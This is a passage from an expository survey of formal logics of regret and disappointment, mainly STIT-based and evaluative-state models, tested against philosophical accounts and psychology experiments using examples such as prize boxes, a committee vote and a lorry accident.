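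The designer must also require at least one possible world to be good for the agent. Otherwise, every fact is vacuously true at all of the agent's good worlds, and the agent both regrets and rejoices at everything it knows it could have prevented.

Lorini and Schwarzentruber place no conditions on how knowledge relates to choice, so an agent may be unsure which options it had. If the woman does not know whether the host would have let her take the right box, she does not know that she could have prevented her loss, and she feels no regret. Herzig and Lorini consider stricter models, in which she could not have this doubt because agents know every possible outcome and their own choice, and are uncertain only about the choices of others.

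### What the formalism costs

A program that has the whole model, such as the nine worlds of rock-paper-scissors, can check any of these formulas by going through the worlds. The task is harder when the program has only a list of statements about people's choices and regrets, and has to work out whether they are consistent or what else follows from them. This problem is undecidable for full STIT with groups, and Herzig and Schwarzentruber proved that this holds even with only three agents.

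The definition of regret uses the "everyone but *i*" operators, which make the logic undecidable when there are three or more agents. Each world can be pictured as a point with one coordinate per agent, recording that agent's choice. "Everyone but *i*" fixes every coordinate except *i*'s, so it moves along a single axis. Herzig and Schwarzentruber showed that every other group operator, apart from the one for everyone together, can be rewritten as a chain of these. With three agents, for example, [1]*p* is equivalent to [1 and 2][1 and 3]*p*. The result is a known logic of multi-dimensional grids, which is undecidable from three dimensions upwards. In *Fixing group STIT*, Khaitovich (2023) attributes this to the logic's ability to encode tiling problems, which ask whether a given set of tiles can cover an infinite plane.

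With only two agents, "everyone but agent 1" is just agent 2, so the definition of regret needs no groups. With three agents, it needs groups even if the question is only whether one of them feels regret. STIT without groups is decidable. According to *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007), testing whether a formula of this logic can be true is NP-complete for one agent, as hard as the same test for ordinary propositional logic. For two agents it is NEXPTIME-complete, which is much harder.

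Herzig and Schwarzentruber also proved that, for three or more agents, no finite list of axioms yields all the valid formulas of group STIT by the usual rules of inference. Lorini and Schwarzentruber overstate this result as a proof that no axiom system exists at all. Herzig and Schwarzentruber conjectured that an unusual extra rule would make an axiom system possible, and Khaitovich has since presented one with unorthodox rules, for a language with an additional operator.

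Lorini and Schwarzentruber solve this by forbidding most nesting. In their fragment, one can state that a group sees to it that a plain fact holds, where a plain fact contains no operators for choice or knowledge. One can also join several such statements with "and" and state that the combination is possible, but one cannot place one "sees to it" inside another. Any formula of this fragment that can be true is true in some small model, and testing whether a formula can be true is NP-complete. Adding knowledge leaves the test NP-complete for one agent and makes it PSPACE-complete for two or more. Logics of knowledge for several agents are already that hard without choices, so being able to express regret does not raise the complexity class.

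In 2009 it was an open question whether the fragment had a finite set of axioms. Lorini and Schwarzentruber's extended version, published in 2011, showed that it does, with or without knowledge operators. That version also covers disappointment, and adds operators for public announcements to model an example from intelligent tutoring systems.

Schwarzentruber and Semmling found that the test for this fragment is NP-complete only if the number of agents is fixed in advance. They also studied a slightly richer language, in which one can say, for instance, that it is possible for one agent to see to it that *p* while another does not see to it that *q*. That language is undecidable with more than three agents.

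Keeping the logic computable also limits what agents can regret. "Could have prevented *p*" places *p* inside a "sees to it" operator, where the fragment allows only plain facts. The host can know that the woman regrets her empty box, because knowledge may apply to any formula, but he cannot regret that she regrets it. By contrast, Azimipour and Naumov's logic allows Pavel to be sad that Sanaz is sad. A designer could add a plain fact such as "the woman is upset", which the host could then regret, but nothing in the logic would connect that fact to her regret.

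### A unanimous vote

Suppose a committee votes 3–0 to close a library. Its three members later learn that closing it saved no money, and they all wish it had stayed open. Each member's good worlds are those in which the library is open.

Under this definition, none of the three members regrets the closure, even though everyone now deplores it. For each member, the other two votes were enough to close the library. If the vote had been 2–1 instead of unanimous, each of the two members in the majority could have prevented the closure and would regret it.

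This is right about the outcome, because no member would have got a better result by voting differently. But people in this position often regret their own vote, and the definition does not capture that regret either. A member does not vote against closing the library in all of her good worlds, because it also stays open if she alone votes to close it. To model this regret, a designer has to include the vote itself in what the member cares about, so that her good worlds are those where the library is open and she voted against closing it.

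Any two members together could have prevented the closure. Lorini and Schwarzentruber define prevention for groups but regret only for single agents, so in their logic the pair's ability to prevent the closure does not lead to any emotion. *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution* extends this kind of analysis to collective responsibility and collective guilt.

Whether the pair is a group is debatable. STIT treats every set of agents as a group, even two who have never spoken. Khaitovich argues in *Plan-restricted group STIT logic* that people form a group only if they share something like a joint intention. In his variant of STIT, which is decidable, a set of agents acts as a group only in worlds that fit their joint plan. In all other worlds, "they see to it that *p*" is true for every *p*, even a contradiction.

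Khaitovich's treatment of groups without a plan does not combine well with the definition of regret. In the 2–1 vote, whether a member of the majority could have prevented the closure depends on what the other two see to. Those two voted on opposite sides and had no plan, so in Khaitovich's logic they trivially see to it that the library closes. This would falsely imply that the member could not have prevented the closure. The definition uses "everyone but *i*" only to hold the other choices fixed, so it does not matter whether the others are a real group.

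### Three boxes

Now the host hides the prize in one of three boxes. The woman picks the left one and finds it empty, and the host leaves the other two closed. She knows the prize is in the middle or right box, but not which.

Under this definition, she regrets getting an empty box. If the prize is in the middle box, she could have prevented the loss by taking the middle box, and if it is in the right box, by taking the right box. These are the only two worlds she considers possible, so she knows that she could have prevented the loss, though she does not know how.

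Herzig and Lorini describe the same gap for an agent who wants a light to be on and can toggle the switch or leave it alone, but cannot see whether the light is already on. The agent knows that one of the two actions will work but not which one, and only knowing which one gives it real control.

It is less clear that regret needs the second kind. The woman may well think "if only I had taken another box", although for all she knows that box was empty too. But the definition's result is the same for a hundred boxes as for three, and it implies that everyone who holds a losing lottery ticket and knows the winning one was on sale regrets the loss. In such cases, the definition describes something closer to bad luck than to regret.

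The logic can express a stricter notion if the designer has a plain fact for each of the woman's possible picks. She would then regret her loss only if she knows that, given the host's choice, she could have picked the middle box and won, or knows the same of the right box. She knows neither while the lids are closed, and learns one when the host opens them. This version needs a separate clause for every option, and it excludes the vague "if only I had taken another box".

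### A parent at the hospital

A more serious problem arises when a parent takes a sick child to the hospital and misses a party because the other parent is away. The best outcome would have been for the other parent to take the child, and the first parent counts only that outcome as good.

| | Other parent away | Other parent at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| **This parent at the hospital** | child treated, party missed (actual) | child treated, party missed |
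| **This parent at the party** | child untreated | child treated, party attended (good) |

According to the formula, the parent regrets missing the party. The parent knows that they attend the party in the only good world, so attending is desirable. The other parent's absence does not force this parent to miss the party, who could have prevented that by going. But the child would then have had no treatment. Lorini and Schwarzentruber explain regret as the belief that the forgone outcome would have been better, and here it would have been far worse. The parent may well be sad about missing the party, but does not regret it in this sense.

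The formula goes wrong because its two halves can refer to different worlds. The party is part of the good world, and another choice would have led to the party, but the formula doesn't require that choice to lead to the good world. This makes no difference in the box story or in rock-paper-scissors, where a single fact, having the prize or winning, decides whether a world is good.

One could add the condition that the agent knows another choice would have led to a good world. The logic can express this, and the parent at the hospital then has no regret. But the condition also removes regret from a parent who went to the party while the other parent was away, leaving the child untreated. Lorini and Schwarzentruber's original formula rightly gives this parent regret about the child. The added condition does not, because going to the hospital would have meant missing the party, and a world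 where the parent misses the party does not count as good.

Choosing the good worlds differently does not help either. It seems clear that the parent who had to go to the hospital should not regret missing the party, that the parent who left the child untreated should regret that, and that a parent who went to the hospital although the other parent was already there should regret missing the party. The original formula gives the last two verdicts only if the child is treated and the party attended at every good world. Then the only possible good world is the one in the bottom right of the table, and whether or not it counts as good, the formula wrongly implies that the parent who had to go to the hospital should regret missing the party.

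Ranking the worlds solves the problem. The parent ranks the good world first, the two worlds with a missed party next and the world with the untreated child last, and regrets an outcome if another choice would have led to a higher-ranked world. All three verdicts are then correct. Regret in cases like this one needs both the ranking, which Azimipour and Naumov's models already contain, and the choices, which Lorini and Schwarzentruber's contain.

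### A loss that nobody could foresee

The player who lost with rock had no reason to play anything else, because she knew nothing about her opponent and every move was equally good beforehand. Under the definition, she still regrets her move, because the definition uses what she knows after seeing both hands.

This agrees with how psychologists describe regret. In Zeelenberg and colleagues' gambles, a person who chose A regrets it when B would have paid more, although nobody could have known which state would occur. Players of simple games think "I should have played scissors" without believing they made a mistake.

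The definition nevertheless treats this player exactly like one who knows that her brother always opens with paper, carelessly plays rock against him, and loses. Both regret losing, but the formula does not capture that the careless player has more to reproach herself with. She knew before playing which move would win, while the player who faced a stranger did not. Lorini and Schwarzentruber's 2009 logic does not represent time and gives each player only one state of knowledge, so it cannot represent both what she knew when she chose and what she knows now.

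A designer could use one model for the moment of choice and another for the moment after it, much as Naumov and Ovchinnikova do for Alex's shopping trip. An assistant could then tell the careless player how to avoid the next loss, and determine that it has no such advice for the other player. The distinction also matters for moral judgements. The thesis *The influence of regret on moral decision making* extends a probabilistic version of STIT with expected utility and an economic theory of regret to analyse moral luck, where people judge an agent for something beyond the agent's control.

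## What is lost when actions are left out

Including actions in a model has drawbacks, so a designer has a reason to leave them out when the emotions being modeled don't require them. Azimipour and Naumov remark that actions are "essential for defining regret" but less important for rejoicing and disappointment, which suggests that a designer may be able to omit them when modeling those two emotions.

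The two approaches can be compared by removing the choices from Lorini and Schwarzentruber's models. This leaves the worlds, the relation showing which worlds each agent can tell apart, and a nonempty set of good worlds for each agent. In such a model, an agent is happy about *p* if the agent knows *p*, *p* is true at every good world and *p* is false at some world. An agent is sad about *p* if the agent knows *p* and *p* is false at every good world. These definitions match the preference-based ones, except that they use the set of good worlds instead of comparing every world with every other.

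### Which emotions depend on actions

The remark about rejoicing does not fit Lorini and Schwarzentruber's terminology, in which rejoicing is the counterpart of regret and elation is the counterpart of disappointment. Azimipour and Naumov pair the words correctly in their introduction, where they report the definition from the 2011 article. Under that definition, an agent is disappointed about *p* if *p* is undesirable for the agent and the agent knows both that *p* is true and that the others could have prevented it. Elation is defined the same way, except that *p* is desirable.

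"The others" are everyone except the agent, acting together. They could have prevented *p* if *p* is true and the agent's own choice does not guarantee it. The four emotions therefore differ in only two ways.

| Emotion about *p* | What the agent wants | Who could have prevented *p*, as far as the agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | not-*p* | the agent |
| Rejoicing | *p* | the agent |
| Disappointment | not-*p* | the others |
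| Elation | *p* | the others |

Without actions, the last column disappears. Regret and disappointment both become sadness, and rejoicing and elation both become happiness. Rejoicing depends on actions as much as regret does, so at most disappointment and elation could be defined without actions.

### Regret cannot be defined without actions

The method Azimipour and Naumov use for sadness can also prove, in a few steps, that regret needs actions, though they do not prove this themselves. The proof uses the two versions of the box story with both boxes open, so that the woman and the host can tell the worlds LL, LR, RL and RR apart. In model A, she picks her box, and in model B, the host hands it to her. The models differ only in the choices.

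Every sentence about knowledge, happiness and sadness then has the same truth value at LR in model A as at LR in model B, and likewise for the other worlds. Plain facts such as "her box is empty" are the same in both models, and the conditions for knowledge, happiness and sadness do not involve choices. Longer sentences, such as "the host is sad that the woman is sad", therefore also have the same truth value in both models.

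But at LR the woman regrets her empty box in model A and not in model B. If some sentence about knowledge, happiness and sadness defined her regret, it would be true at LR in one model and false at LR in the other, which is impossible. The same argument at LL shows that rejoicing cannot be defined without actions. Adding more emotions to the language does not help if their definitions use only knowledge and evaluation.

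A designer might try to avoid this by adding a plain fact, "the woman picked her own box", and counting her as regretful when she is sad and knows that fact. This gives the right answers for the boxes but fails when someone has made a choice and no other choice would have helped, as with each member of the committee that voted 3–0 to close the library.

### When disappointment is just sadness

Disappointment does reduce to sadness if the agent has only one available choice, like the woman in model B. Her single cell contains every world, so her choice guarantees only what is true everywhere. The others could therefore have prevented *p* whenever *p* is true but false at some other world. If *p* is undesirable for her, it is false at all her good worlds, and she has at least one. She knows this because it is a fact about the whole model. The condition that the others could have prevented *p*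 adds nothing, so she is disappointed about *p* exactly when she knows *p* and *p* is false at every good world, which is the definition of sadness in a model with good worlds.

By the same reasoning, elation reduces to happiness, but here the condition about the others still excludes desirable facts that are true in every world, since nobody could have prevented them. The non-triviality condition excludes such facts for happiness.

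Disappointment and sadness differ when the agent's own choice guaranteed the bad result. Suppose a woman can take $10 or bet on a coin toss that pays $100 for heads and nothing for tails. She sees how the coin lands even if she does not bet. The coin counts as an extra agent, and her only good world is the one where she has the $100.

If she takes the $10, she is sad that she does not have the $100, because she knows this and it is false at her only good world. But she is not disappointed, because taking the $10 guaranteed that she would not have the $100, however the coin landed. This fits the psychologists' account. They say disappointment compares the outcome with other results of the same choice, and taking the $10 gives the same result either way.

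| What happened | Undesired fact | Sad | Regretful | Disappointed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes the $10, heads | no $100 | yes | yes | no |
| She takes the $10, tails | no $100 | yes | no | no |
| She bets, tails | no $100 | yes | no | yes |
| She picks the left box, prize in the right | empty box | yes | yes | yes |

A model without actions gives the same answer in all four rows, because it doesn't represent whether her own choice determined the outcome or whether the others' choices did. In the second row both did, since choosing the $10 ruled out the $100 and so did the coin.

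That row also shows that sadness can be a poor description, since the woman has $10 and has just seen that a bet would have left her with nothing. Lorini and Schwarzentruber's definitions describe her better. Under them, she rejoices that she has some money, because a bet would have lost it. The model without actions also makes her happy that she has some money, but it does so even after heads, when a bet would have won her ten times as much.

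Disappointment in general also cannot be defined without actions. Suppose the woman's brother makes the decision for her and takes the $10. The worlds, her knowledge and her preferences are the same as before, but she now has only one choice, so she is disappointed about not having the $100. Any sentence that defined disappointment without actions would have to be true here and false when she takes the $10 herself, and the argument about the boxes rules that out. Azimipour and Naumov are still right that actions matter less for disappointment than for regret. Someone who is sad is also disappointed unless, for all she knows, her own choice guaranteed the result.

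Even when actions are included, the definition of disappointment misses some differences. After the 3–0 vote, each committee member is disappointed that the library closed, because the other two together could have kept it open, but has nothing to regret. If the vote had been 2–1, the same would be true of the member who voted to keep the library open. The definitions therefore assign the same emotions about the closure to someone who voted for it and someone who voted against it, though the first presumably feels worse about her vote.

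### What a model without actions makes easier

The advantage of Azimipour and Naumov's logic, which leaves actions out, is that it allows statements about emotions to be nested to any depth. Lorini and Schwarzentruber's restricted logic mostly forbids this. For example, when Sanaz and Pavel end up in the same restaurant, Sanaz is happy that Pavel is happy that she is happy that they are together. Both logics have a complete set of axioms, so completeness does not by itself favour leaving actions out.

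A program with a complete model can ignore the restriction on nesting. For example, if the host wants the woman to have no regrets, his good worlds are LL and RR. In model A at LR, she regrets her empty box, and he could have prevented that by putting the prize in the left box. He therefore regrets that she regrets it, which a program can confirm by checking the four worlds.

Leaving actions out also means the designer doesn't have to decide what would have happened. Azimipour and Naumov's gift story has four worlds, and Sanaz sends nothing in one of them. A STIT-style version would let Sanaz choose whether to send the gift, and would treat the mail as an agent with three options: deliver everything, lose the gift or lose the card. Each combination of choices needs a world, so there would be six. The one world in which Sanaz sends nothing would become three, which differ only in what the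 mail would have done if she had sent the gift.

With these extra worlds, we can ask whether Sanaz could have prevented Pavel from ending up without a gift. If she sent nothing, she could have prevented it only if the mail would have delivered the gift. She does not know whether it would have, so she has no regret by Lorini and Schwarzentruber's definition, which requires her to know that she could have prevented the outcome. She is not disappointed either, because sending nothing guaranteed that Pavel would get nothing. The simpler model correctly represents her as sad. For her to have regret in the larger model, the designer would have to leave out the possibility that the mail loses the gift, or weaken the definition to require only that she think sending the gift would probably have worked.

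### Good worlds or a ranking

A designer who leaves actions out still has to choose between marking some worlds as good and ranking the worlds. Sometimes the choice makes no difference. If the only good world in the gift story is the one where both the gift and the card arrive, all of Azimipour and Naumov's results about who is happy or sad stay the same.

In their lottery, however, the good-worlds definition makes Sanaz happy that Pavel lost when she wins, whereas the ranking definition does not. Her only good world is the one where she wins, and she knows that Pavel lost, which is true in that world and false in the world where he wins. Under the good-worlds definition, anyone who is happy about a fact is also happy about everything that follows from it, except what is true in every world. An assistant that relied on this definition would conclude that every lottery winner is happy that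 each of the other players lost.

Azimipour and Naumov point out a different problem in the example with two restaurants, where it is not obvious which worlds are good. A world could count as good for Sanaz if she gets a positive payoff, which includes both worlds where she and Pavel are together, or only if she gets her highest payoff, which leaves just the one where they are both in the Russian restaurant. Ranking the worlds instead avoids having to make this choice.

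The coherence axiom says that if someone can be happy about each of two facts, one of them implies the other. The axiom fails if only Sanaz's highest payoff counts. When both diners are in the Russian restaurant, she is happy that they are in the same restaurant and that she is in the Russian one, because each fact is true in her single good world and false in some other world. But neither fact implies the other, since they could be together in the Iranian restaurant, or she could be alone in the Russian one.

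With a ranking, she cannot be happy both that they are together and that she is in the Russian restaurant. The first would require her to prefer being together in the Iranian restaurant to being alone in the Russian one, and the second would require the opposite. With good worlds, she can be happy about both, since the definition never compares these two worlds, because neither is good.

The failure of coherence also has an advantage. Azimipour and Naumov had to defend the axiom against the example of a student with good grades in maths and French. If the student's only good world is the one with two good grades, the student is happy about each grade separately, as most people would expect. If only the maths grade is good, the student is happy about maths and sad about French. Likewise, Sanaz can say that she is glad she came to the Russian restaurant and mean it literally. But the proof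 that the axioms are complete depends on coherence, so a designer who prefers these answers cannot use those axioms unchanged.

### Adding choices as an extension

A designer can also start without actions and add them later, as Lorini (2021) does in *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change*. In the basic logic, each agent has an information set containing the worlds it cannot tell apart from the actual one. The agent ranks these worlds by plausibility and, separately, by desirability. It believes what is true at the most plausible worlds, and it strongly desires *p* if every world in the information set where *p* is true is more desirable than every one where *p* is false.

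The extension labels each world with the action that each agent takes there, and adds only three axioms. Two state that every agent takes exactly one action. The third states that if an agent considers each agent's action in a combination possible on its own, it also considers the whole combination possible. STIT has a similar requirement, but it concerns what can in fact happen rather than what an agent considers possible. A combination of actions may also lead to several worlds, so the designer need not invent an extra agent for chance. Lorini proves that the axioms are complete with and without choices, although both systems include a rule of inference with infinitely many premises.

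Lorini applies the extended logic to two vehicles that meet at a crossroad. Each can stop or continue. A vehicle that stops loses time, and if both continue, they collide and both lose time. Each strongly desires to avoid a collision and to avoid losing time. The logic then implies that stopping is a best response (at least as good as any other action) if the other vehicle continues, and that continuing is a best response if the other stops.

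This suggests a definition of regret that Lorini does not give, in which an agent regrets its action if another action would have been better given what the others did. After a collision, both vehicles would regret continuing. But the logic cannot express this once they know they have collided, because an agent ranks only the worlds in its information set, which no longer includes any without a collision. Naumov and Ovchinnikova's preferences have the same limitation.

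One could apply the definition to the model as it was before the vehicles moved, but best responses depend only on the most plausible worlds. If the first vehicle believed that the second would stop, the second stops in all of those worlds. Every action is then trivially a best response to the second vehicle continuing, so the first vehicle has no regret, even though its mistaken belief led to the collision. Lorini's logic also has a plain preference operator, which compares all the worlds in the information set, however implausible. With that operator, the first vehicle would regret continuing unless it had completely ruled out that the second would continue.

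Large models are a problem with or without choices. *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes* (de Lima, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) describes a card game in which four players each hold five cards from a set of 50. The game has 5.5 × 10²³ possible worlds, too many for a program to list. The paper's program instead stores a list of beliefs for each agent, including beliefs that certain facts bring the agent a reward or a punishment. A world is attractive to an agent if at least one fact the agent believes to be rewarding is true there, and repulsive if at least one fact the agent believes to be punishing is true there. The program answers a question about the agents by translating it into a logical formula and passing it to a solver, without listing the worlds.

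In one example, a boy called Bob believes that tidying his room is tiring, that being tired and losing his television time are bad, and that crêpes are good. He prefers not to tidy. His mother can threaten to take away the television, promise crêpes, or persuade him that tidying is not necessarily tiring, and any two of these are enough to reverse his preference. In a version with 60 children, the model has 2¹⁰⁸⁰ worlds, and the program took 5.67 seconds on a laptop to check whether every child would prefer help with tidying.

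The framework can express something close to sadness. An agent is completely repelled by *p* if every world where *p* is true is repulsive, including worlds the agent no longer considers possible. An agent that believes *p* and is completely repelled by it is in much the same state as someone who is sad about *p*, though its belief may be false.

The program by de Lima and colleagues cannot represent regret, because its only actions are changes of belief. An action can add a belief to an agent's list or remove one, but it leaves all other facts as they are. The program can therefore represent the mother's promise, but not Bob's tidying or the fact that he could have tidied his room and had crêpes. To represent what Bob could have done, a designer could mark some facts, such as whether the room is tidy, as under Bob's control. Bob could then have prevented *p* if changing those facts, while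 holding fixed the facts that other agents control, would have made *p* false. The designer would also have to specify how the remaining facts, such as whether there are crêpes, depend on the ones that people control.

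## Whether regret requires one's own action

The proof that a model of regret needs actions assumes Lorini and Schwarzentruber's definition, under which people regret only what they know they could have prevented. Some philosophers reject this definition, and psychologists have tested it in experiments.

### The spectator and the lorry driver

In 1976 the philosopher Bernard Williams wrote that the thought behind regret in general is something like "how much better if it had been otherwise". Anyone who knows about a state of affairs can regret it in this sense. Williams separated this from agent-regret, which people feel about what they themselves have done or caused. His example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. As Richardson explains, agent-regret differs from remorse because it does not involve self-blame, but Williams thought it would still move the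 driver to try to make amends. The philosopher Jay Wallace doubts that a blameless driver would do this, or that other people would think it reasonable.

An evaluative-state model can represent a passer-by who regrets an accident that hurt a child. She knows that the child is hurt and prefers the worlds where the child is unhurt. Azimipour and Naumov define this state as sadness.

Under Lorini and Schwarzentruber's definition, the driver can regret the accident only if he had a choice. Suppose he can take the high street or the bypass, and the child can run into the high street or stay on the pavement. The accident happens only if he takes the high street and the child runs out. Given what the child did, he could have prevented the accident by taking the bypass. He knows this afterwards, and there is no accident in any of his good worlds, so he regrets it. The definition does not depend on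 whether he drove carefully, and in this respect it agrees with Williams.

The model treats the driver and the child alike, because either could have prevented the accident by choosing differently. The same is true of a dispatcher who could have sent the lorry by another route, or a mother who could have kept the child at home. If they all know this and wanted the child to be safe, the logic assigns them the same regret. They may well all regret what they did, but only the driver ran over the child. The "sees to it" operator does not single him out either, because his choice of the high street did not guarantee an accident. The child might have stayed on the pavement.

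The definition also assigns the driver no regret about the injury if a second lorry was following so closely that it would have hit the child anyway, because he could not have prevented it. A designer could add the fact that the first lorry hit the child, which the driver could have prevented and therefore regrets. But the dispatcher could have prevented that too, and so would also regret it. To represent agent-regret, a model has to record whose action caused the harm as well as who could have prevented it.

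### Richardson's case for a wider notion

On Richardson's account, the driver and the passer-by feel the same emotion about different things. The account has two parts:

1. A situation for regret arises when a person takes one state of affairs to be actual and another to be possible but not actual, and the actual one is worse with respect to something the person values.
2. Regret occurs when the person feels the discomfort that this situation produces.

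The opposing view restricts regret to a person's own actions, or more narrowly to their past mistakes. Richardson argues against each restriction. Regret need not be about the past, because someone can regret that they will never see a criminal face justice. The person only has to believe the matter is settled.

People can also regret things that were not mistakes. The lorry driver made no mistake, and people who knowingly choose the lesser of two evils may regret the evil while believing they chose correctly. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson objects that the function of regret is to make people change their policies, and that a blameless driver has no policy to change. Richardson replies that people often feel terrible and change nothing, and that regret may have several functions or none.

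The restriction that matters most for formal models is that regret must concern something the person did, failed to do or caused. Richardson's counterexamples include Eleanor Roosevelt, who reportedly said her greatest regret was not having been prettier, and an only child who feels uncomfortable when imagining life with siblings. The only child never hoped for a sibling and resents nobody, so "disappointment" and "anger" do not fit, and "sadness" is vague.

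Jacobson's objection to such cases uses the example of Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who appeased Hitler at Munich in 1938. If people can regret what others did, then Churchill or a present-day historian has as much standing to regret the Munich agreement as Chamberlain, which seems odd. Richardson answers that regret is fitting only if the event affects something the person values. The war damaged things many people value, so many can regret the agreement, but only Chamberlain can regret having played the part he did.

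A possible-worlds model cannot fully capture this answer, because Chamberlain's thought "I signed it" and Churchill's thought "Chamberlain signed it" are true in the same worlds. The designer again needs a record of who did what, and a rule that treats a person's own deeds differently from other people's.

The first part of Richardson's account does not require an action, so an evaluative-state model can express it, but its comparison is much weaker than Azimipour and Naumov's. It requires only one possible state of affairs that is better in one respect, which almost everyone can find almost all the time. Richardson accepts this, and explains that people often feel no regret because they are not attending to the alternative or because another feeling is stronger. A program that used only the first part would predict regret almost all the time, and it would need a model of attention to apply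 the second part.

On Richardson's account, a parent who missed a party to take a sick child to the hospital can regret missing it, because going to the party would have been better in one respect. Lorini and Schwarzentruber's formula gives the same result, which is wrong only if regret depends on comparing outcomes as a whole.

Surveys cannot easily settle how broadly to define regret. Richardson cites the psychologist Janet Landman's observation that researchers often assume regret concerns actions and then ask questions that exclude other regrets. Experiments can still show whether making the choice oneself changes what people report.

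### Undoing an event in imagination

Zeelenberg and colleagues asked students to recall an intense regret or disappointment and then mentally undo it by completing up to four sentences beginning "If only". The first sentence is the most informative because it presumably contains the alternative that came to mind most easily.

| What the first sentence changed | 65 students who recalled a regret | 65 students who recalled a disappointment |
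|---|---|---|
| Their own behaviour | 44 | 26 |
| Their own character | 8 | 10 |
| The situation | 13 | 29 |

The difference is in the direction that the "could have prevented" condition predicts, but 26 of the disappointed students also thought first of something they could have done differently. The formal definitions allow a person to feel both emotions at once, as the woman who picked the empty box does. Students who recalled a regret also reported both, rating their regret at 8.3 out of 10 and their disappointment at 6.5.

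These students remembered different events, so the events may explain part of the difference. Two further experiments by the same researchers kept the event constant. In one, 50 students imagined missing the bus for a day trip. In the scenario, they had stayed out late with a friend and forgotten to set the alarm, but a cash machine was also out of order and protesters stopped their tram. Half wrote down two ways their own choices could have been different, and the other half wrote down two ways the situation could have been different.

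Students who had changed their own choices expected to feel more regret than disappointment (8.0 against 7.0), while those who had changed the situation expected more disappointment than regret (7.0 against 5.8). The other experiment, with 140 students and a story about a video recorder that broke down, had a similar result even though each student rated only one emotion.

Neither kind of formal model predicts this, because the event, options and preferences in the story were the same for both groups, so a formula about the story has the same truth value for both. The groups differed only in the alternative they had just imagined. "Could have prevented" correctly describes the alternative associated with regret, but a model would also have to represent which alternatives a person is thinking about.

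### The dispute over responsibility

Connolly, Ordóñez and Coughlan argued in 1997 that regret does not depend on responsibility. In their stories, students on a university course all end up in the same moderately good class section. In one version the students decide whether to move, and in the other a computer reassigns them. Participants rated how happy each student would be. The ratings depended on whether the student's original section had been better or worse, but not on who had made the decision.

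Zeelenberg, van Dijk and Manstead (1998), in *Reconsidering the Relation between Regret and Responsibility*, objected that this measured happiness, not regret. They repeated the design with 60 students and asked about both emotions. The ratings below are for Alan, who moved from an excellent section to the moderately good one.

| Average rating for Alan | The computer moved him | He chose to move |
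|---|---|---|
| Happiness (−5 to 5) | −3.5 | −3.0 |
| Regret (1 to 9) | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| Disappointment (1 to 9) | 7.4 | 6.1 |

Alan's regret was about twice as high when he had made the choice, but the difference in happiness was not statistically significant. A second experiment, in which each of 80 students read only one version, gave nearly the same results.

The two versions of Alan's story are like the two versions of the box story. An evaluative-state model cannot distinguish them, which matches the happiness ratings, while the "could have prevented" condition matches the regret ratings. The formal definition of disappointment fits less closely. If Alan chose the section, his choice guaranteed that he would be in it, so he is not disappointed about being there, but he can still be disappointed that the teaching was not better. Because the definition gives only a yes or no for each fact,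 it cannot predict that his disappointment falls only from 7.4 to 6.1.

*Regret and responsibility* (Ordóñez and Connolly, 2000) reports two new experiments that largely confirmed the effect of choice on regret. But Ordóñez and Connolly also found that regret can appear when the person made no decision, and that gains and losses from the status quo may influence it more than responsibility does. Zeelenberg, van Dijk and Manstead replied that the original conclusion had been premature because it rested on an indirect measure. Their own data allow for some regret without a choice, since participants rated Alan's regret at 3.5 when the computer moved him, on a scale where 1 means no regret. Choosing clearly strengthens regret, but a definition that excludes everyone who had no choice is stricter than ordinary usage.

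### A scale that avoids the word "regret"

Part of the disagreement may be about vocabulary. Marcatto and Ferrante (2008) point out in *The Regret and Disappointment Scale* that one dictionary defines regret as sorrow over circumstances beyond one's control. They asked Italian students to imagine missing an important work meeting, either because of their own decision or because of events they could not control. For the 140 students asked a single question about how much regret or how much disappointment they felt, the answers did not distinguish the two stories. Even when the events were uncontrollable, regret averaged 5.1 out of 7 and disappointment 4.5.

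Their scale asks about the components of each emotion instead. One item measures how sorry people are about what happened. Two items measure regret without naming it by asking whether people wish they had chosen differently and whether they feel responsible. Two more measure disappointment by asking whether people wish events beyond their control had gone differently and whether they think those events caused the outcome.

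Students who used the scale were about equally sorry in both stories (5.7 and 5.5). But the regret items averaged 5.4 for the story about a decision and 2.9 for the story about uncontrollable events, while the disappointment items averaged 3.5 and 5.8, respectively.

The items correspond closely to the formal conditions. Regret and disappointment both involve being sorry, just as both involve sadness in a model without actions. The other items concern whether the person or something else could have prevented the outcome. The scale cannot show that regret requires responsibility, because its definition of regret already includes responsibility. It does show that people can recognise these conditions even when they do not connect them with the words "regret" and "disappointment". An assistant that needs to know whether a user has regret in the logicians' sense should therefore ask whether the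 user wishes they had chosen differently, not whether they feel regret.

In a further experiment, a neighbour's parked car added to the delay caused by the student's own decision. Both regret and disappointment are then correct under the formal definitions, which do not rank them, but the students did when asked what would have made things go better. Of the 48 students, 37 picked a different choice of their own and 11 picked a different course of events.

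### Acts, omissions and unusual choices

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two investors in 1982. Paul considers moving his money from company A to company B but leaves it where it is. George moves his money from B to A. Both later learn that they would have been $1,200 better off with shares in B. When 138 people judged who would feel more regret, 92% chose George.

Both men could have prevented the loss, so both regret it under Lorini and Schwarzentruber's definition, and both are sad in an evaluative-state model. Neither model explains why George should regret it more. STIT logic treats keeping the shares as a choice like any other and does not mark it as inaction. The logic can therefore represent regret about omissions without being extended, but it cannot represent that regret as milder. Adding amounts of money would not help, since the two men lost the same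 amount.

One possible reason for the difference is that people expect investors to leave their money alone. Feldman and Albarracín (2016) found that people regretted action more than inaction when social norms favoured inaction, but that other norms could weaken or reverse the effect. Personal habits can also act as norms. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) describes two preregistered studies with 684 people, which repeated classic experiments and again found stronger regret after exceptional behaviour than after routine behaviour. If the woman with the boxes always takes the left one and loses on the day she tries the right one, people would expect her to feel worse than someone who always takes the right one and loses. The formal definitions give both people the same regret. A designer could mark one option as normal for each agent and add regret for departing from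 it, but neither kind of model does this.

The gap in regret between acts and omissions may also depend on people comparing the two directly. In the course experiment, participants who rated both students gave a regret rating of 7.2 to Alan, who had chosen to leave a better section, and 4.7 to Bob, who had chosen to stay in the moderately good one. When each participant read about only one student, the ratings were 7.7 for moving and 6.1 for staying, and the difference was not statistically significant.

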